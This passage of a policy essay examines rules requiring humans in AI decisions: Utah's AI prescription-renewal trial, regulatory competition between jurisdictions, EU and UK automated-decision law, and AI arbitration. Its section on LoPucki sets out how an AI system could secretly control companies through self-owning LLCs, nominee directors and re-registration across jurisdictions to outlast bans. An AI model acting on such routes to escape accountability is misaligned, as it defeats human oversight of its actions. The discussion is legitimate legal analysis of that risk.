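In the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information first, a second doctor reviewed the case. Overall, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the AI's recommendations. Out of 1,000 requests, that would mean 720 recommended renewals, about 65 that the first doctor did not immediately accept, and about 22 that neither doctor accepted. Doctors would have considered the AI overly cautious in about 87 of the 280 cases where it did not recommend renewal.

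These figures come from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also knew what the AI had recommended, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. The second doctor saw only cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the rate from 91% but not lower it. Both doctors relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they would have had little chance of noticing if it had failed to ask about a symptom. A better test would have a doctor interview some of the same patients without seeing the AI's notes.

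The evidence from before the launch was no stronger. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study, which covered people with new complaints rather than those renewing a drug they had taken for years.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Cases where doctors and the AI disagreed carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers trying to make the system misbehave had found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited, and has since begun an independent review of the data.

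Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because the doctors had thought many of its refusals too cautious. That would help patients whose renewals were wrongly delayed. But a looser system will usually also approve more prescriptions it should have stopped, and the published rates do not measure how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

### The medical board's demand

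On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter calling for the state to suspend the trial immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, since doses need adjusting and new drugs can interact with old ones. The American College of Physicians made a similar case, adding that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a condition is getting worse.

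The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the licensing division and the AI office replied that the program already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should take such positions in public meetings. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, said the company was following "the process as designed", according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The state's reply dealt with the present stage of the program and not the later stages, which were the board's main worry.

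The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave a fuller answer two weeks later. It points out that human renewals are often routine too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with limited attention to recent test results, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity supplied without asking the prescriber. If so, some of the judgment the board wanted to protect was already a formality before AI was involved.

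The memo also concedes that a patient's full medical record matters most in long-term illness, and Doctronic decides without one. The office nevertheless proposed only to encourage patients to share their records, reasoning that the list of drugs already excluded those needing routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memo itself uses as an example of why recent kidney tests matter.

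The criticism had some effect. The state removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. The memo also proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor at about day 90. A working group of the board now meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposed trials.

### Self-interest, safety and access

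Licensing boards have sometimes protected their members' incomes in the name of safety. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters in the 2000s ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the dentists' complaints that prompted the letters were about low prices rather than injuries. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from competition law, because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise it.

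All eleven signers of the Utah letter were clinicians. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) from March list two members who represent the public, and neither signed. One of the doctors didn't sign either. That pattern fits self-interest, but it also fits the possibility that clinicians know more about what can go wrong. Refills are a poor example of a profitable monopoly, because doctors often renew prescriptions without a paid visit and complain about the workload, which Doctronic cites as a cause of burnout. Doctronic has a clearer financial interest because it also sells $39 video visits, and more refill users could mean more customers for them.

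The access argument for AI prescription renewals is strong for some patients. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Without an AI renewal, someone in that position who runs out of blood pressure pills may have to go without them. Pavelle says that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. But his examples of friction include being unable to afford the drug, which a chatbot cannot fix, so the number of deaths that faster renewals could prevent is unknown.

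Patients who already have a doctor may miss check-ups if the trial renews their prescriptions. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for a check-up. The trial could therefore help patients without a doctor but harm those who have one, and the state does not yet know which group uses it more.

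Expanding pharmacists' powers might bring much of the same benefit. David Nau, a pharmacy professor quoted in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), points out that a pharmacist knows which drugs a patient is collecting and can measure her blood pressure, whereas Doctronic must rely on what she reports. But pharmacies have limited hours, and in rural Utah the nearest one may be far away.

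### What the named doctor contributes

Nau expects a Doctronic doctor to remain the listed prescriber when the AI decides alone. In the last stage of the trial, that doctor's name will mostly appear on renewals that no doctor has seen. In the first results, neither doctor accepted 3% of the recommendations. If the system issued 1,000 renewals a month and the same share were unsuitable, a review of a 5% sample would include one or two of the 30 unsuitable renewals, and a 10% sample about three. The doctor could call those patients, although some would already have collected a 90-day supply. For the 900 or more renewals outside the sample, the doctor would be the prescriber in name only.

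Sampling is more useful for detecting a general decline in the system, but it is slow. If the unsuitable share doubled to 6%, a month's sample of 50 would contain three on average. An unchanged system would produce three or more by chance in nearly one month in five, so a single bad month would be weak evidence of a decline.

The name also identifies someone to sue. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and the state requires companies in its prescribing trials to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. According to Nau, Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for the AI's mistakes. But its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The AI office's May memo called for Doctronic to delete the disclaimer and stop applying the cap to AI renewals. Patients can sue the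 company directly, so the doctor is mainly a second defendant, but a useful one because malpractice law centers on professionals' duties.

During the trial, Utah's licensing division will not take disciplinary action against a doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and does not deal directly with patients or other providers. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the state's published assurance that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". It also gives the least involved doctors the most protection, since a doctor who phoned a patient to check on a doubtful renewal would no longer qualify. The state could reply that she would then be practising medicine in the ordinary way and should follow the ordinary rules. Still, the threat of discipline is one of the main reasons for naming a person, and Utah has suspended it for doctors who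 do nothing beyond being named.

The best argument for the named doctor is that she may set the rules rather than decide each case. According to the AI office's answers, doctors approve each refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set". Medicine already works this way for flu vaccinations, where a doctor's standing order lets nurses vaccinate anyone who meets certain conditions. A doctor who decided which patients on blood thinners must see a human, and who could halt the system if she disliked its results, would have real authority over thousands of renewals. In Utah, though, the company, the state and its clinical advisers negotiated most of the conditions. A company doctor who joined later and couldn't change them would bear liability and correct the occasional prescription, but she would add only her name to most of them.

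### From refills to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved a service from Nolla Health that uses AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. It was one of three new trials that could eventually provide care without human review, according to Vaidya (2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

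The terms suggest that the state had learned from Doctronic. At first, two independent doctors must approve every acne prescription. Doctors can review prescriptions afterwards instead only once they and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and the system has missed none of its mandatory stops over hundreds of cases. In the last stage, doctors check at least 10% a month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids the company from the outset to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Whether the system meets the 95% threshold will depend heavily on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic's results would fail if only the first doctor's verdict counted (91%) but pass if either doctor's approval were enough (97%).

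Doctronic's 12-month term ended that same month. The office can grant up to two one-year extensions, but neither is automatic.

Utah says its agreements do not license AI to practise medicine. But Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that, whatever the arrangement is called, the state was "giving something that is not human a medical license". Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills that would explicitly license AI medical services. In Congress, David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the FDA had authorised it and state law allowed it to prescribe the drug in question. Quarles suggests that the bill could displace state trials like Utah's, but each state could still refuse to let AI prescribe. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in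 January 2027.

Letting programs hold medical licences would remove the need for a doctor who is responsible in name only, but legislators would have to find a substitute for professional discipline. Revoking a faulty program's licence would protect all its patients at once, whereas a board has to pursue careless doctors one by one. But all those patients would also lose their usual source of prescription renewals on the same day, which might make a regulator hesitate.

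## How competition between jurisdictions can wear down a rule

A company that can choose where to operate, as Doctronic did when it approached Utah, gives governments a reason to relax their rules. A state may then drop a requirement it believes in because keeping it would drive away too much business.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states each require a human to make a certain decision, and each values its rule at v. Some of the affected business can move between them. If only one state drops its rule, it gains business worth m and the other loses the same amount. If both drop their rules, no business moves. With v = 3 and m = 5, the payoffs are as follows, with State A's first.

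| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| A drops the rule | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by dropping it. If B drops the rule, A gets −2 by keeping it and 0 by dropping it. A does better by dropping the rule either way, and so does B. Both therefore drop it and get 0, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both kept it. This happens whenever m is greater than v. If m were 2, both states would keep the rule.

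Two states that face this choice every year can sometimes avoid ending up with both dropping the rule. A state that drops it first gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3 that year, but if the other state then follows, it gets 0 instead of 3 in every later year. The threat of that loss is enough to keep the rule in place unless a government values each year's payoff at less than 40% of the previous year's. The threat works only if each state notices what the other is doing.

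With many states, some may become havens even if the rule is worth more to each state than its own mobile business. Suppose there are 50 states, each with mobile business worth 1, and the rule is worth 3 to each (v = 3). The first state to drop the rule would attract business worth 49 from the others. More states would follow and split the business until 16 had dropped the rule. A seventeenth would get business worth about 2.9 by dropping it, slightly less than the 3 the rule is worth. The other 34 states would keep their rules but lose all their mobile business to those 16.

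Governments can also keep a rule in name but make it easy to satisfy. Suppose a state weakens its rule so that an unthinking signature is enough. The signature is worth 1 to the state because it reassures voters, and it drives no business away. If the other state keeps the real rule, the weakened rule yields 6, made up of 5 in business and 1 in reassurance. If the other state has dropped or weakened its rule, it yields 1. Weakening the rule is therefore better for each state than keeping or dropping it, and both end up with 1. With these numbers, competition leads states to reduce human decisions to a formality rather than repeal the rule.

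### What makes business leave

How much business a state would lose by keeping a strict rule depends partly on whether it must accept what other states allow. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that a national bank could charge customers in other states the interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota removed its interest caps in 1980, and Citibank moved its credit card business there the next year. Customers in states with strict caps then lost much of their protection, although those states had not repealed them.

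The cost of the human step also matters, and AI can raise its share of the total. An hour for a human decision adds little to a dispute that takes a lawyer 60 hours, but it becomes most of the cost if AI does the lawyer's work in minutes.

The table ranks six kinds of decision-maker by how exposed a demanding human-decision rule would be, starting with the most exposed.

| Decision-maker | Can the activity move? | Must other places accept the result? |
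|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Yes, by registering elsewhere | Usually |
| Arbitrators | Yes, the parties choose the legal seat | Over 170 countries enforce foreign awards, with exceptions |
| Doctors | Companies can move, most patients can't | Rarely, because the patient's state usually requires its own licence |
| Judges | Some commercial cases can | Usually within the US, less reliably abroad |
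| Legislators | No | No |
| Voters | No | No |

A court could refuse to enforce an AI arbitrator's award on grounds of public policy. If courts in large economies did this regularly, few companies would gain by arbitrating in a permissive country.

Competition between jurisdictions threatens the rule for doctors more than the rule for judges, mainly because of the money involved. A company that renews millions of prescriptions can save a great deal by launching where the law requires less review. Most criminal and family cases have to stay where they are, and businesses that dislike the courts can already arbitrate. Courts have competed for some cases, though. In 1931 Nevada cut its residence requirement for divorce to six weeks, and people seeking divorces came from across the country.

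Competition between jurisdictions puts almost no pressure on voters to delegate to AI, though they may have other reasons to do so. A company would not move a factory to a country because its citizens could vote by AI proxy.

### The dispute over company law

American lawyers have argued about competition between states since the 1970s, mostly over Delaware, where more than half of large listed US companies are registered. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware was leading a race to the bottom. Managers largely decide where a company registers, so states attract companies by favouring managers over shareholders. Cary wanted federal minimum standards so that no state could gain business by setting weaker ones.

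Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in 1977 that if Delaware let managers cheat shareholders, investors would notice and pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it more expensive to raise money and would be easier to take over, so managers would register their companies elsewhere. Roberta Romano developed this view in *The Genius of American Corporate Law* (1993). She argued that a small state that depends on registration fees has a strong reason to give companies good law.

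The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found that between 1981 and 1996, Delaware companies were generally worth more than similar companies registered elsewhere. But Guhan Subramanian found no such advantage for larger companies in any year from 1991 to 2002, and the advantage for smaller ones disappeared after 1996. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that states whose laws protected managers from takeovers kept more of their local companies, which supports Cary's argument.

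US states appear to compete more for public companies now than in 2002, when Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar called such competition a myth because only Delaware was making a serious effort to attract them. Tesla moved its registration to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge voided Elon Musk's pay package. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling shareholders.

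Even if Winter was right about shareholders, his argument covers only people who can refuse the deal or demand a better price, as investors can when AI runs a company badly. It does not cover a pedestrian hit by one of the company's vans.

### Strict rules that spread

Competition can also make rules stricter, an outcome David Vogel described in 1995 as the "California effect". California set tougher limits on car emissions than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them to sell cars there. Once they had developed cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. In 1977, Congress let other states copy California's standards, and more than a dozen did.

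Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers, so most large companies accept its rules rather than leave. They often apply those rules worldwide because running two systems would cost more. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers everywhere.

Human-decision rules are less likely to spread in this way because a company can easily follow them in one jurisdiction only. A lender can send German applications to a human reviewer and let software decide the rest. Other governments may still copy the rule, as several did with the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions.

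Access to a large market can still protect the rule at home. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, so a lender that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to meet the requirement for a human step when serving French customers. Competition is a much greater threat to rules that depend on where the decision-maker is registered.

### LoPucki's argument about companies without humans

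Company law is mostly of that kind. A 1999 ruling under European law let a company formed in Britain do all its business in Denmark, even though its owners had chosen Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) cites an estimate that British limited companies soon made up more than a tenth of new companies in Germany. In 2008 Germany introduced a company form with a minimum capital of €1, compared with €25,000 for its standard form.

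LoPucki, an American law professor, argues that the same freedom would make it almost impossible to keep AI from controlling companies. He starts from a method that another law professor, Shawn Bayern, devised for putting software in charge of a limited liability company (LLC). In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern describes a founder who creates an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to act as a program determines, transfers any necessary equipment and intellectual property to the company, and then leaves. The program is still not a legal person, but its output directs a company that can own property and make contracts.

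Some statutes require an LLC to have at least one member. A founder can meet that requirement by creating two LLCs, making each a member of the other, and then withdrawing from both.

LoPucki extends the argument to ordinary corporations. Delaware's rule that directors be natural persons applies only if a corporation has directors, and the statute lets founders give management to someone else. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document states that it has no board and that an LLC will manage it. Delaware granted the charter. This is good evidence that officials will register such a company, though a court might still object.

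If a state closed this gap, the company could leave without moving an office or a computer. It could form a new company elsewhere, transfer its assets to it and dissolve. Other jurisdictions would usually accept the new state's law on who may control the new company. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning companies that AI controls. If an AI system had a company in each, on average one would survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would allow such companies is about 65%.

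Governments would also struggle to find these companies, because they often do not know who controls the companies they register. LoPucki describes an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22% required no identity documents at all. Jason Sharman, who led the research, had earlier formed a Nevada corporation whose founding documents did not mention him. The corporation opened an account at a large American bank with a scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address.

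Finally, LoPucki argues that states have a financial reason to leave the gap open. Company fees and taxes provided 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. He expects competition for this money to lead to "no meaningful regulation at all", since companies can always register somewhere with looser requirements.

He thought that preventing or controlling such companies would require direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on its control of companies, disclosure of every company's real owners, and international systems for tracing money. He cited an estimate that an ownership disclosure bill had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed a similar law in 2021, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed most of the law's effect.

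### Why a human director is not enough

LoPucki's survey of eight foreign jurisdictions suggests that little would change even if a state required every company to have a human director and forbade companies to opt out of having a board. China, Germany, India, Japan and Switzerland required companies owned by other companies to name people to act for them. Britain required at least one human director, but the owner could appoint two companies as additional directors to outvote the human.

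An AI could also control a company through a compliant human. Businesses in many countries supply nominee directors, who agree to act on somebody else's instructions. Their contracts typically let the client dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. By law, directors must still act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, but a nominee who refused instructions on those grounds could soon be dismissed.

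LoPucki cites records listing two people as directors of more than 4,000 companies each. A director working 1,800 hours a year could give each company about 27 minutes. Even an honest director could do little for a company in that time, and the director's decisions would be a formality.

The rule still makes somebody answerable for certain duties. In India, the people an LLP (a form of partnership) designates must make sure it files its documents, and they are liable for penalties if it breaks the rules. LoPucki thinks Swiss and Chinese law give the required humans a more substantial role.

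A stricter state could limit the number of boards on which one person may sit. India caps company directorships at 20, which would leave 90 hours a year for each company. But a director who gives a company real attention costs much more than one who only signs documents. According to LoPucki, directors of large American public companies earn $200,000 to $400,000 a year to prepare for and attend four to eight meetings. If a state required small companies to buy even a fraction of that attention, many would register elsewhere, whereas they have little reason to leave a state whose rule they can satisfy with a cheap nominee.

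Public companies are harder for AI to control secretly. American law requires anyone who holds more than 5% of such a company's shares to disclose the holding, and investors expect directors to be reputable people. LoPucki concludes that an AI system could conceal its control of a public company only by committing securities fraud.

### Replies to LoPucki

Bayern thinks AI-controlled companies add little danger, because a program could already do much the same with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki answers that a human might refuse to do something terrible and would fear prison. He adds that an AI system can copy itself into new companies more easily than anyone can recruit accomplices. LoPucki's own evidence on nominees weakens his point about refusal, because a nominee who acts for 4,000 companies may not know what any of them is doing.

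Another critic, Matthew Scherer, doubts that courts would let an LLC continue after its last member had left. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, says that the model statute for LLCs dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. His main answer is the pair of LLCs that own each other. He adds that the method needs to work in only one state, because others would almost certainly recognise the company. LoPucki agrees on that point, but while Bayern says legislatures could repeal the relevant provisions if they had the will, LoPucki expects the sale of charters to prevent it.

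In *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, Blaszczyk argues that no race is under way because the ordinary LLC is already about as unregulated as a company can be. Wyoming, Vermont and Tennessee passed special laws to attract blockchain-based organisations, but Blaszczyk finds them less permissive than ordinary LLC law. This is a good reason not to expect American LLC law to loosen much further, but it is not very reassuring, because competition has few restrictions left to remove.

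LoPucki probably underestimates the power of large markets. He acknowledges that a government can seize a foreign company's local assets or make compliance a condition of doing business, but observes that governments generally let the place where a company is registered regulate its structure. A big economy could change that policy, although European law and the US Constitution limit what individual member states and American states may do. A company that wants American or European customers could not easily ignore a demand to name the people who control it.

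*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes allowing AI to run companies but requiring identifiable human owners. Each company would have a secure digital certificate, and only actions carrying it would legally bind the company. Courts could trace a harmful action to the owners and hold them responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The proposal aims to preserve accountability without requiring humans to make each decision. A state that adopted it alone would face the same competition from other jurisdictions as one that required human directors.

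Argentina's government is openly trying to win this competition. In May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to allow companies run by AI agents or robots, with or without human shareholders. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), the aim is to attract AI businesses that would rather not have a human board. But the most autonomous type of company in the bill would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed.

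The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that such companies would leave nobody clearly accountable. In Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), President Javier Milei replies that a company at least has assets that its victims can claim. This protects victims only if the company keeps enough money to pay them, but owners can set up companies that own very little.

Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reports that a Senate committee resumed debate on the bill in August despite criticism. The government then decided to change the bill, mainly the part on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). It had still not become law in late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) warned that Argentina could become a laboratory of "artificial impunity".

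### Falling behind without losing business

A human-decision rule can be costly even if no company leaves. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, but slower decisions limit one country's growth to 2% a year while the other grows by 3%. After 25 years, the faster country's economy is about 28% larger, and it can afford a bigger army. A government worried about its rivals will consider this loss in addition to any businesses that leave, so it may drop a rule it would otherwise have kept.

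Legislators are more exposed to pressure from faster governments than to the threat of companies leaving. The United Arab Emirates, for example, hopes to use AI to make laws much faster, and its neighbours may feel they have to keep up.

A percentage point of growth is a generous assumption, though. If a factory takes three years to plan and build, and an official spends two weeks reviewing the permit, removing the review saves little more than 1% of the time. Human decisions cause longer delays when many must be made in sequence. A research programme with 1,000 steps, each waiting an hour for approval, would lose about six weeks.

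In combat, a few seconds can matter. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so it comes about ten kilometres closer while a sailor takes ten seconds to confirm a shot. For this reason, some warships already have guns that can fire automatically. A government cannot use access to a large market to make its rivals require human confirmation. It would need an agreement with them and a way to check that they complied, which is difficult when a software setting may determine whether the same weapon waits for a human.

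## What competition has done to human-decision rules so far

The European Union has postponed its main rules on human oversight of AI. Late preparations explain part of the delay, and the fear of growing more slowly than the United States and China probably explains much of the rest. The threat of losing business to a laxer country explains little of it, because companies that moved abroad would still be covered by the AI Act if they supplied AI in the EU or if people there used their AI's output.

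### The EU's postponement

The duties in Article 14 of the AI Act were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay for high-risk uses such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) made the delay law and took effect six days before the original deadline. The duties will now apply to these uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

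The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to technical standards that were late and national authorities that were set up late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The European standards bodies did miss their original deadline of April 2025. But the missing standards are a better reason to postpone the duties on software design than those on staffing. The EU also postponed the duty to give a trained official the authority to reject a draft, which an agency can do without a technical standard.

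Some effects will outlast the delay. A company that puts a system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Suppliers of CV-screening software therefore have 16 more months to bring exempt products to market. The original Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. The regulation also permanently weakened a general duty to make sure that staff understand AI, so organisations must now support AI literacy but need not guarantee "any specific level" of it. People who oversee high-risk systems will still have to be competent once the high-risk rules apply.

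Bauer argues that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether the human behind an AI system is a real safeguard. That claim is too strong for decisions about individuals, because Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to those decisions.

### The attempt to narrow Article 22

Article 22's exception for fully automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract is narrow, because European regulators read that word strictly. A bank whose staff could assess a loan application will struggle to show that full automation is necessary. The Commission proposed to allow fully automated contract decisions even when a person could have made them, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

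The member states at first seemed to side with the critics. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the change. In April the country chairing the negotiations proposed a middle way in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Article 22 would remain a prohibition with limited exemptions, but a recital would loosen the test of necessity. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) explicitly allows a company to fully automate a decision even if a human could also have made it.

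The Commission's idea thus survived less conspicuously in the recitals, which judges use to interpret the law. A bank with a hundred loan officers could then automate every refusal, and an applicant would deal with a human only by demanding one afterwards.

None of this is law yet. On October 21, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position, and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, and the two sides must then negotiate.

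Officials have said openly that they want to make Europe more competitive. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* quotes the Commission on "the urgency of restoring Europe's competitiveness". White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Ireland's European affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, promised lower compliance costs and more innovation. But governments accepted less than business wanted. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Competition with other economies put Article 22 on the agenda, but domestic politics has so far limited how much it is weakened.

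### Britain's new default

In 2021 a British government taskforce recommended removing Article 22 from UK law. Ministers consulted on the idea and dropped it the next year. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets software alone make most significant decisions, with human review on request. It keeps the old limits mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act's rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026.

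Ministers presented the Act as a way to raise growth and estimated that it would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. That figure covers the whole Act, much of which does not concern automated decisions. Britain resembled the first state to drop its rule in the game between two states, hoping to gain an advantage over neighbours that kept theirs. It was not trying to stop lenders from leaving for the EU, where the rule was just as strict.

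The EU market also restrained Britain. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to Britain only while the Commission judges British protection adequate, and many British companies depend on that judgment. In December 2025, after examining the new Act, the Commission renewed its adequacy decision until 2031. Abolishing the safeguards entirely would have put the renewal at risk.

### Federal pressure on American states

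On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it, he set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. His stated reason was that fifty sets of rules would hold back American companies in a global race.

A state competing with others for business can still keep a rule that it values more than the business it would lose. Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, takes that choice away, even from a state that would have lost no business. Pre-emption can also stop a race to the bottom if the national law sets a high minimum, as William Cary wanted for company law, but the order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

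A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Congress could override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

The order's effects are clearest in Colorado, whose 2024 AI law it criticised. That law would have let people appeal to a human, where technically feasible, against automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the law. The next month Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law drops a broad duty to guard against discrimination by algorithms but keeps a qualified right to human review.

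Competition for technology companies was weakening the law even before the federal government added pressure. Governor Jared Polis signed the original law with misgivings about its effect on the technology industry, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025, four months before the federal order.

The order matters less for most public offices, because it told officials drafting a federal law not to propose overriding state rules on a state government's own use of AI. That exception would cover most rules for judges, legislators and benefits staff. A year after the order, Maggy Krell was still preparing her amendment on lawmaking in California.

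### Where governments added rules

Over the same two years, at least eight American states and three countries enacted laws that require a person to make, review or oversee certain decisions. This count excludes court guidelines, drafts, Colorado's right to review on request, and rules that only restrict job titles, such as Oregon's. Most of the laws date from 2025, and several took effect in 2026.

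| Decision | Where | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to cover health care | Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas | AI may not refuse alone; Arizona requires a doctor to review each denial individually |
| Therapy | Illinois, Nevada | AI may not provide it |
| Decisions by public officials | Montana, Virginia | A person must review certain AI decisions (Montana) or make the decision in criminal cases (Virginia) |
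| Court rulings | Italy | The magistrate decides on law, facts and evidence |
| High-risk or high-impact uses | South Korea, Vietnam | People must oversee the system |

This fits the theory that rules weaken only where businesses can leave, but a simple race to the bottom would not easily explain it. A health insurer needs a licence in the state where its customers live, so it cannot avoid the Texas rule by moving to Utah. The insurance laws resemble the one California had passed in 2024, which suggests that states were copying a stricter state.

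Virginia tested the theory almost directly in March 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a broad bill on high-risk AI, warning that it would cost the state jobs and investment, but signed a bill requiring that officials, rather than software, make decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. Unlike a company choosing where to build its next office, a defendant charged in Virginia cannot choose to be sentenced in another state.

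The number of laws is a poor guide to how much they achieve. An insurer's doctor could satisfy the weaker laws by signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did. Legislators face little opposition to rules that companies can satisfy so easily.

### Whether other countries would enforce an AI's award

Parties to an international arbitration can choose where it legally takes place, so competition between countries should be strong. National laws differ on whether the arbitrator must be human. Scotland allows only individuals to serve, the Netherlands and Spain require natural persons, and France requires them only in domestic arbitration. The English statute does not expressly require a human, but it ends an arbitrator's authority on death, which suggests its drafters assumed the arbitrator would be one. These rules mostly predate AI, and natural-person requirements were usually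 meant to exclude companies.

Suppose two companies agree in writing that an AI system will decide their dispute, with London as the legal seat and no human involved. The loser has assets in Spain, and the winner asks a Spanish court to enforce the result under the New York Convention of 1958.

The court would first have to decide whether the AI's output is an arbitral award. The Convention refers to awards made by "arbitrators" and by permanent arbitral bodies, without defining either. In 1981 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the Convention to the result of an informal Italian procedure that had only the force of a contract. A judge could treat an AI's output the same way, leaving the winner to sue for breach of contract.

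If the output does count as an award, the loser needs one of the Convention's listed grounds for refusal. One ground is that the tribunal's make-up departed from the parties' agreement, but here they had agreed to the AI. Another is that a court at the seat has annulled the award, which would be a serious risk in Edinburgh and a smaller one in London. The loser could also argue that it had no proper chance to present its case, for example because the system ignored a document.

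The remaining ground for refusing to enforce an award is the public policy of the country where the winner seeks enforcement. Judges generally read this ground narrowly, and in 1974 a federal appeals court in New York limited it to violations of a country's "most basic notions of morality and justice". Spain's requirement that its own arbitrators be human would not automatically count as one of those notions, but a Spanish judge could decide that it does.

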